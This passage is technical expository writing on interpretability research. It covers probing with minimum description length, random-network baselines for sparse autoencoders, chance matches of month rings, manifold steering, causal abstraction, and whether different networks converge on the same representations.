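Accuracy doesn't show how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort with prequential coding, with the probe as the network that learns. The sender and the receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. Instead of retraining after every label, both sides retrain the probe once the sender has transmitted 0.1 per cent of the labels, then 0.2 per cent, 0.4 per cent and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, which the sender has to encode without a probe, the total is

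L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the activations, the probe learns it from a small sample and the remaining labels cost little.

The table shows their results for parts of speech, with random labels made as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
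|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels took fewer bits to encode in all ten.

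They also tried a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL(β‖α) is the number of bits needed to move from α to β. The expectation is over weights drawn from β. This method removes neurons that save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. On layer 1, the probe for the real labels kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260.

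A short code shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't show that training put the property there.

### What untrained networks can do

To isolate the effect of training, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's learned word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger set of texts, probes labelled parts of speech with 91.3 per cent accuracy from the embeddings alone, 95.7 per cent from the random network and 97.8 per cent from the trained network's first layer. The random layers had learned nothing, but they mix information from neighbouring words into each activation, which the probe can use.

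The corresponding code lengths were 462, 294 and 192 kilobits, so the random layers account for 168 of the 270 kilobits saved. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so the random layers account for only 68 of the 579 saved. Because the share that an untrained network can explain varies so much between tasks, each study needs its own comparison with an untrained network. The frozen-probe result on orbits does not include this comparison.

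Raw inputs are another useful baseline, because they show what a probe could read before the network did any processing. Word embeddings serve as this baseline for place names. The comparison is fair only if the probes are equally powerful. A probe's R² tends to rise with the number of inputs, so Barenholtz also reduced the language models' activations to 300 components, the size of his word embeddings. Matching the probes is hard. In the raw-input test by Internò and colleagues, for example, the two probes shared weights across the grid in different ways.

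Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many directions called features, need no labels. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe what each feature responds to, then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance. The features from random networks therefore reflected real patterns in the text, which the random weights had preserved.

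Trained and random networks can produce these results without containing the same things. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas features in trained networks respond to a wider range in later layers. Features for single tokens are easy to describe and score. In the version of the test used by *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, the judge sees 14 passages, ten of them random. If the description is "the word *river*", the judge only has to look for that word. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring procedure.

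Another response is to test whether the same features reappear across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the feature descriptions could still score highly. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one better than the description scores do, but it doesn't show that the descriptions of the stable features are correct.

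The autoencoder also needs its own random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of it at random values or kept them close to random. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's output, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One baseline is only partly random, because its directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can therefore still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its start. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applied a similar check to its own method for detecting fine-tuning. The method worked as well with random directions as with trained features, so the paper concludes that the detection is not evidence about the features.

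### Enough candidates to match anything

A search through enough planes can find a ring of months in calendar order by chance. Ignoring starting point and direction, twelve points can be ordered around a ring in 11!/2 = 19,958,400 ways, so a random arrangement has about a 1 in 20 million chance of matching the calendar. But the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B have 131,072 features, and each pair of features defines a plane in which the months could form a ring, which gives about 8.6 billion planes. If the months fell in random order in each plane, about 430 planes would show them in calendar order.

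Most features do not respond to months, which reduces the number of candidates. But a researcher can also try other layers and models, and count a line, a horseshoe or a helix as a success. The days of the week have only 6!/2 = 360 orders, so anyone who looks at a few hundred random planes should expect a match.

The rings that Engels and colleagues found are strong evidence because finding them took little searching. Even if the researchers had tried all ten pairs among GPT-2's top five directions of variation, the chance of the months falling in calendar order by accident would be about 1 in 2 million. Mistral's ring of weekdays is weaker evidence, although it lies in the top two directions. Checking 18 layers for it would raise the chance of an accidental match to 5 per cent.

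Automated searches make this problem more pressing. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a method that groups features by when they are active and examines the shape each group spans. One example is a curve for temperature, with a feature for cold weather at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. The method forms the groups without labels, which limits the opportunities for a chance match. But to judge the examples, a reader would need to know how many groups the search produced and how many had no recognisable shape.

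The best protection against a false match is to predict the shape before looking, as Shai and colleagues did with the fractal of beliefs. A prediction that specifies the process, the shape and the layer leaves only one candidate to test. Otherwise, researchers can correct for the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false match at 5 per cent with m candidates, the probability of each match arising by chance must be below 0.05/m. For 8.6 billion planes, this threshold is about 6 in a trillion. The probability of calendar order arising by chance is more than 8,000 times higher, so the match would need further support, such as even spacing.

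This correction is too strict when candidates overlap, as planes that share a feature do. Researchers can instead shuffle the names of the months, repeat the entire search and record the best match. If they do this 1,000 times, the real match should be better than at least 950 of the shuffled ones. New sentences about the same months offer limited protection, because an accidental arrangement of the twelve words would show up in those sentences too. Abbreviations, month names in another language or a separately trained model make a better test.

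### When a match says almost nothing

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman described the extreme case of this problem. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. On this view, we know the pattern of relations among physical things, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Newman objected that such knowledge is almost empty, because a relation, in the logician's sense, can be any list of pairs.

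We can assign each person in a family of 20 a different marble from a jar of 20, and call one marble the "parent" of another whenever the first person is the second one's parent. The marbles then have exactly the structure of the family tree. This works with any 20 objects, so we learn only how many marbles there are from the fact that *some* relation among them matches the family tree, an objection Russell accepted.

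The 50 cities are a milder case. For almost any 50 points in 4,096 dimensions, some linear function turns the activations into latitudes, so the existence of such a function tells us little beyond the fact that there are fewer cities than dimensions. (Intervention studies face the same difficulty if they allow unrestricted maps between a network and an algorithm.)

The claim that a network mirrors the world therefore needs a mapping that researchers fix in advance. The network itself determines part of this mapping, because the activations for Lisbon are the ones it computes when it reads "Lisbon". The rest is the function that converts activations into coordinates. Researchers have to limit how complicated this function may be, fit it to some cities and then test it unchanged on others. The marbles can't be tested this way, because we can pick another marble for each new relative.

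Researchers must also specify which relations they are testing. Lisbon is close to Madrid by distance and to Rio de Janeiro by language, so a network could match one relation and miss the other. The relation among the activations must be one that can be defined without an atlas, such as the distance between two points. "Belonging to cities that share a border" can't be defined that way, so using it would repeat the trick with the marbles.

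Finally, researchers need a metric, which is a rule for measuring distance, and a standard for how close the match must be. Pairs of activations can rank differently depending on whether distance is measured in a straight line, along a curve, or after a probe has stretched some directions. GPT-2 puts the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order but spaces the recent ones further apart, so it matches the calendar if only order counts, but not if equal durations must have equal lengths. Researchers can choose either standard, but a probe on frozen activations cannot show which distances affect the network's output.

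## Whether the model uses the structure it contains

To intervene on the ring of months, researchers might overwrite January's position with April's, for example, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The output should then match what the model produces for April, and everything unrelated to the month should stay the same.

This second requirement matters because damaging a network also changes its output, so researchers compare the edit with edits of equal size in unrelated directions. They also need to predict the new output before making the edit. In the Othello experiments, for example, the edited network had to produce moves that were legal on the altered board.

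If the values lie on a curve, researchers can also test whether the network uses the curve's shape. If moving between two activations in a straight line works as well as following the curve, the network does not use the curvature.

### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two routes in work for Goodfire. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations at the start and the end, and let t run from 0 to 1. The straight path is

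(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

The other path uses positions u₀ and u₁ along the curve and a function s that turns a position into an activation:

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The mountain-car model predicts images of a car in a valley. Its encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each stretch of the valley and fitted a curve through the averages. Only steering the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly. On a straight path the car can jump, because the curve folds back on itself and distant positions in the valley can have neighbouring activations.

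The images are better evidence than the correlation reported with them. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along a curve of "outputs", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these outputs from how close each activation lies to the average for each position, without using the predicted images. Both curves come from the same activations, so a close match is unsurprising.

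For the days of the week, the outputs are the model's actual answers. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the average output probabilities for the seven days and for all other words combined.

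To measure how unnatural a steered output p is, they compared it with the nearest point q on the output curve:

D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is summed over 50 points on each path, and the sums are averaged over different start and end values. The table also includes three similar tasks: adding months, moving forward in the alphabet and adding years to a person's age. The correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

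| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Total D, along the curve | Total D, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the total by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But for weekdays, even the straight path has an average D of only 0.019 per point. If the natural output gave one day a probability of 1, an output at that distance would still give it 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the average point along the curve. For ages, the same calculation gives 0.58 for the straight path and 0.81 for the curve. These averages understate the disruption near the middle of the straight path, where most of it occurs. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that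 some of the words the model produces there are not days of the week.

Steering along the curve also replaces less of the prompt's activation than straight steering does. It changes at most 64 components, while straight steering overwrites everything. This should matter little for weekdays, because 64 components can hold all the variation among 49 prompts. For ages, with 909 prompts, some of the curve's advantage may come from preserving the rest of the activation. Steering along a straight path through the same 64 components would separate this effect from the effect of the path's shape.

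Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the original activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only 32 of the components in which the activations vary most, so it could not find paths outside them that might produce the same outputs.

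### Where in the network the edit takes place

By layer 28, the model has largely computed its answer. Replacing the activation with the average for questions whose answer is Tuesday should produce "Tuesday" whether or not the seven averages form a ring. Points between the averages test the geometry itself, but so few layers remain that a gradual change in the activation can turn almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities.

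Gupta and colleagues, who had found that movement around the ring does not change the hour a model predicts, also compared early and late edits. When they changed the name of the day at layer 2 in the same kind of arithmetic question, the output moved in steps, hardly changing near each of the seven days and changing quickly between them. The steps became more pronounced as the edit passed through more layers.

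The researchers then measured how strongly small changes in any direction at layer 2 affect layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest around the seven days, in regions that extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The names of the days in the vocabulary explain part of the pattern, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those words from the output. They caution that nobody fully understands why such regions form.

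A point halfway between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring by 21 to 27 per cent but stayed close to one day's spoke. Late steering can therefore split the output between two days with activations that, at least in these sentences, the model does not seem to use for its own uncertainty.

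Ordinary text also shifts the whole ring. In web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for the same day were scattered over a distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Removing the shift that each context caused for all seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23. Overwriting an activation with a fixed average erases this shift, while adding the difference between two days' activations preserves it.

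The weekday results therefore show that the last layers use the ring of answers, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around a ring. The evidence that Llama adds ordinary numbers in its middle layers suggests that it does not find the answer this way. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their edits target the output directly and that experiments changing intermediate quantities would be more interesting.

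The number of characters in a line is one example of an intermediate quantity. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to predict when the next line begins, so it needs to track how many characters the current line contains, although this number never appears in the text. In a 2025 study, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model represents the count along a smooth curve, and they linked the curve to the computation that places the line break. This is more informative than linking a ring of answers to the answers themselves, because the model has to use the count to predict something else.

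### When a bigger push is not enough

An intervention can also produce an impressive number without testing the hypothesis. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, one of which, IRIS, predicts each frame as a series of tokens. In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and the paddle's with an R² above 0.99. Zhang then pushed the activations in a middle layer along each probe's direction:

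h′ = h + αw

Here w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

Almost any direction that affects the output could produce this correlation. Zhang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero without a push and grows roughly with the square of α when pushes have a small effect. For evenly spaced pushes starting at zero, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. The result therefore shows that the network responds to the pushes, but not that it processes them as a new position for the ball.

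To show that IRIS uses the ball's position, a push along the ball's direction would have to move the ball in the predicted frame by the amount the probe indicates, while leaving the paddle and bricks where they were. A random push of equal size should not have the same effect. Zhang found that a push along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as one along the ball's. This suggests that IRIS is more sensitive to the paddle's direction, but it does not establish that the predicted paddle moved. The mountain-car images are more convincing because the car visibly appears in a new place.

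### When the map does the work

Even an intervention with exactly the right effect can be misleading if researchers have too much freedom in choosing how to edit the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make this objection to causal abstraction, a formal version of the intervention test. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate values, such as the starting month and the number of months to add. They then look for a reversible function φ that rearranges the network's activations so that each value has its own set of numbers. The test works like this:

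1. Run the network on two inputs, such as "six months after August" and "two months after March", and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the first input's numbers for the starting month with those from the second.
3. Reverse φ and let the rest of the network run.
4. Check whether the output matches the algorithm's after the same swap. Here it should be "September", six months after March.

Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible function, then whenever a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some φ passes every such test. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every answer, some activation makes the network produce it.

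The first assumption means that an activation identifies the whole input, so φ can work like a table of the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After the swap, the inverse of φ can work like a second table, which selects an activation that makes the network output "September". The calendar knowledge is then in φ, and the network could have stored all 144 answers without representing the starting month separately. This is a causal version of Newman's problem with the marbles, because researchers can construct the match after seeing what it has to achieve.

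The researchers also trained such functions. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi find a mango and that Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second and then chooses the other person. With a flexible φ, interventions produced the output this algorithm predicts in 100 per cent of test cases, even in language models with random weights. Because these models could not do the task at all, φ must have supplied the computation needed for it.

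A linear φ came close to this accuracy only in the fully trained version of a 410-million-parameter model. Requiring φ to be linear therefore makes the test somewhat informative again, because it now separates a trained model from a random one. But the requirement is an assumption about how networks store information. A linear φ can isolate the plane that contains a ring, but it cannot straighten a curve so that one number gives the position along it.

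The choice of φ can also change what we conclude about a trained network. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, a linear φ worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the relevant values had become harder to extract. A flexible φ worked almost perfectly in every layer. Without knowing how the network stores the values, we cannot tell whether the linear φ missed structure that was there or the flexible φ supplied structure that was not.

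In practice, a flexible φ does not match every proposed algorithm to the model. For one that copies the first input before comparing, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that a learned φ works on new inputs. However, the perfect scores on random models came from examples held out of training, so testing on held-out sentences similar to the training ones is not enough to guard against false matches.

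Researchers can use other safeguards from work on probes, such as fitting the same kind of φ to an untrained network or counting φ's complexity as part of a description length. Sutter and colleagues note that the research on probes never settled how to balance complexity against accuracy. The comparison with an untrained network is still clear on the mango task, where the flexible φ scores just as well when the model hasn't been trained.

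Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should intervene on positions along curves fitted to naturally occurring activations, which "helps rule out degenerate solutions". The reply works fairly well for the weekday ring. Sutter and colleagues trained φ to make the interventions succeed, whereas the averages and a standard smoothing rule determine the weekday curve before any intervention, so the curve has little room to store a table of answers.

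Fitting a curve to natural activations still leaves researchers some freedom. They can draw a smooth curve through seven points in any order, and the smoothing rule decides where it runs between them. The evidence comes from the outputs along the curve and from the calendar order being the shortest route through the points, which Gupta and colleagues confirmed. It would be stricter to fit the map on one task and then use it unchanged on another, because a hidden table of answers for the first task would be of little help there.

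### Used for one task, missing from another

Testing whether a model can use a structure for more than one task is easiest when the model has only just learned the structure. Researchers assign unrelated words to the squares of a grid and list the words along a random path from square to square. A language model that reads a long list starts to arrange its activations for the words like the grid, with words from neighbouring squares close together, which it could not have learned from its training text.

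Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama's activations as it continued a walk on a 5 × 5 grid. Moving the activations along one dimension of the fitted surface changed the position from which the model continued the walk, but had little effect on the other dimension. So the model uses the grid to predict the next word.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also use the structure elsewhere. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it has no causal effect on the response, even if a probe can read it. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and on words arranged in a line.

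In the first experiment, the walk appeared either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the word the model had to predict. The models usually named a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message. The arrangement of their activations during the walk was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the user's message.

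After the walk, the second experiment gave the models pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down", and the models had to apply the rule to another word. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was only about 40 per cent for both "one down" and "two down". For "one down", a model could score 33 per cent by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one in the walk.

The result for "two down" is no more impressive. Only eight pairs on a 4 × 4 grid follow this rule, and together they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt showed six pairs and the first word of a seventh, which leaves three unused words. Picking one of these at random, with no knowledge of the grid, would also be right 33 per cent of the time.

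Difficulty with the rule cannot explain the whole failure. When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word, some exceeded 75 per cent on the same grid. Longer walks and examples of solved tasks did not help. Two 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer a grid from the walk. Reasoning models did better when the words were arranged in a line.

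The open models may have failed because they lost much of the grid's structure before the task required it, rather than because they kept it intact and failed to use it. Their activations for the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their evidence that the structure was inert is indirect.

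A model can be steered successfully on the walk and still fail on the new task. The steering result supports the claim that the model uses a structure, but the failure counts against the claim that one compact internal model serves many tasks. To test both claims, researchers could swap the grid positions of two words in the activations, then ask for the next step of the walk and for the word two squares down. If the model relied on a single map for both tasks, the same edit should change both answers to match the new positions.

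## Whether different networks arrive at the same structure

A structure found in a single network may be an accident of how engineers built and trained it. If many separately trained networks arrive at the same structure, the agreement probably has a common cause. One possible cause is the world that the data describe, just as two surveyors who have never met might draw the same map because they measured the same island.

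Networks may also develop the same structure because they were built and trained in similar ways. Language models learn from largely the same web pages, and most are transformers, an architecture that favours certain arrangements whatever the data. Many image models learn from categories that people assigned to photographs, so they may agree because they were trained on the same categories. Agreement between two networks is therefore better evidence about the world when they have less of this in common. A network trained only on images and one trained only on text share less than most pairs.

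### Images and text as views of the same events

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events behind them are the reality.

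"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that as networks become larger and more general, training narrows the range of solutions they can reach. Its reasons are that few solutions work for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and that training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones.

For one idealised case they also give a proof. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one caption. A network receives pairs of photographs and learns to tell pairs from nearby moments apart from random pairs, a method called contrastive learning. If f(a) is the network's list of numbers for photograph a, the best possible network satisfies

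f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Since photographs and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on the captions therefore ends up with the same table of similarities.

The formula closely resembles the co-occurrence table behind the ring of months, and neither contains a rule for how one event leads to another. The one-to-one assumption is also unrealistic, because no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", as Huh and colleagues concede, and most captions leave out most of the picture. As a partial check, they shortened detailed captions to various lengths and found that image and language models matched more closely when the captions were longer.

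*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also compared how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs with language models' activations for 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. However, people named the colours and wrote the text, so human perception could be the common cause.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks can have different numbers of activations, so researchers cannot compare their coordinates directly. They can instead check whether both networks place the same inputs close together. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this share over all inputs.

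Suppose an image model places five pictures along a line, with the beach at 0, the harbour at 1, the cat at 5, the tiger at 6 and the dog at 8. A language model places their captions in a different order, with the beach at 0, the harbour at 2, the dog at 5, the cat at 6 and the tiger at 9. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

| Input | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
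|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | harbour, cat | harbour, dog | 1/2 |
| Harbour | beach, cat | beach, dog | 1/2 |
| Cat | tiger, dog | dog, tiger | 1 |
| Tiger | cat, dog | cat, dog | 1 |
| Dog | tiger, cat | cat, harbour | 1/2 |

The score is 0.7. For n inputs, two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is not impressive. The score does not depend on exact distances. The tiger is three times as far from the cat in the language model as in the image model, but the cat's row still counts as a perfect match.

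Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks had more similar internal structure. Sixty of the 78 belonged to one family of networks, trained by contrastive learning on different collections of real and artificial images. The result may therefore partly show that networks trained on realistic images resemble each other.

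The comparison between images and text is more informative. It used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and measured how far a picture's 10 nearest neighbours in an image model matched its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with an image model. Some of the image models had learned without labels, so shared labels cannot easily explain the whole trend. Agreement was higher for CLIP, which was trained on images together with captions, and fell when CLIP was trained further on image categories.

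The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The agreement is real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference. The test is also fairly coarse, because the ten nearest of 1,024 varied pictures may share no more than a broad subject, such as ships or churches. With a million pictures, the ten nearest would be much more alike, and the models would have to agree on finer distinctions to keep the same score.

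### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j in one network and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, both measured from the average input, then

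CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums in linear CKA include each input's similarity to itself, which is high in every network. With many activations and few inputs, these terms dominate. For two unrelated networks with d activations each, varying equally in all directions, linear CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 activations and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the effect is usually smaller.

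Depth also inflates the measured similarity between networks. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try all pairs and report the best score. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole search over layers, and did this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled searches exceed, and the corrected score is

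max[(score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 pictures, as in the original study. The table shows how strongly the language models' ability correlated with their agreement with image models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
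| Mutual nearest neighbours | which inputs are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | similarities among shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the distances between them or their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. That seems fair, because the main evidence in the original study by Huh and colleagues was the nearest-neighbour score, which still shows convergence after the correction. Huh and colleagues chose that score after CKA showed only a very weak trend. Choosing a measure after seeing the results is a weakness, but the corrected figures support the choice.

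*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and does not depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. The paper therefore introduces a global score that does not depend on exact distances. For each network, all inputs are linked into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the example with five pictures, the image model's tree links them in the order beach, harbour, cat, tiger, dog, and the language model's tree links them in the order beach, harbour, dog, cat, tiger. The trees share two of their four links, beach to harbour and cat to tiger, so the score is 0.5, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

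With the same correction for chance, agreement on this tree also generally rose with the models' ability. You et al. conclude that relations converge at both scales, while distances converge much less. However, the tree still depends heavily on local structure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour and these links make up at least half of it. Networks that agree locally will therefore agree on much of the tree as well.

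Their evidence on distances depends on how strict the test is. They weight each shared link by

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks, and τ here sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network still counts 0.91. At τ = 0.01, which they call moderate, it counts less than 0.0001, and even a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37. Lower scores at stricter settings are therefore inevitable. The rise with ability also flattened, which is more informative, although scores near zero leave little room for a rise. The results rule out nearly identical distances better than they rule out roughly similar ones.

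### Causes that the correction leaves in place

Comparing the scores with those for shuffled captions corrects for agreement that arises by chance. It does not correct for agreement that comes from shared data, architecture or human choices, because shuffling destroys that agreement along with any that comes from the world. The corrected scores therefore show that there is a common cause but do not identify it.

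*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, CKA similarity averaged 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike. The paper attributes much of the similarity to their shared architecture. The input may also contribute, since Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserve patterns in the text they process. Under either explanation, a CKA of 0.6 between trained models is little evidence of what they learned.

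The inputs matter for trained networks too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers compare activations, which depend on the chosen inputs as well as the model, so the models and their size are unlikely to explain the agreement fully. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If nearly every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass, two networks may group the same pictures together because both respond to dogs, because both respond to grass, or because one responds to each. Their similarity scores would be equally high in all three cases. The paper suggests testing how the networks use their representations in actual tasks.

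Model stitching, an older technique, partly tests whether different networks arrive at the same structure. Huh and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which Lenc and Vedaldi fed the early layers of one image network into the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer. The combined network still worked well, even when one part had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. This shows that the later layers can use another network's activations, though the fitted layer accounts for part of the match.

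### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, or vector. They took a million vectors from each of two models, with no texts in common, and trained a translator called vec2vec to convert vectors from either model into the other's format. Because no text had a vector in both sets, the translator could be trained only on how the vectors in each set were arranged.

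The translator passes vectors through a common intermediate format. Its training penalises four kinds of failure:

- A second network can tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector changes when it goes into the intermediate format and back.
- A vector changes when it goes to the other model's format and back.
- Translation alters how similar the vectors are to one another.

Jha and colleagues tested their method by translating the vector of a new text and checking whether the correct vector was the closest among 8,192 candidates. It was the closest in 91 per cent of translations from GTE to GTR, which come from different families of language model. Across all pairs of text models, the figure ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. Some of the perfect scores mean little, because vectors from models of the same family matched almost perfectly without translation.

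Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, does not reliably show whether a translation method has found the right vector. In translating from a model called Granite to one called E5, vec2vec and a standard matching method had similar scores, 0.85 and 0.83, but vec2vec found the right vector 98 per cent of the time and the standard method almost never did.

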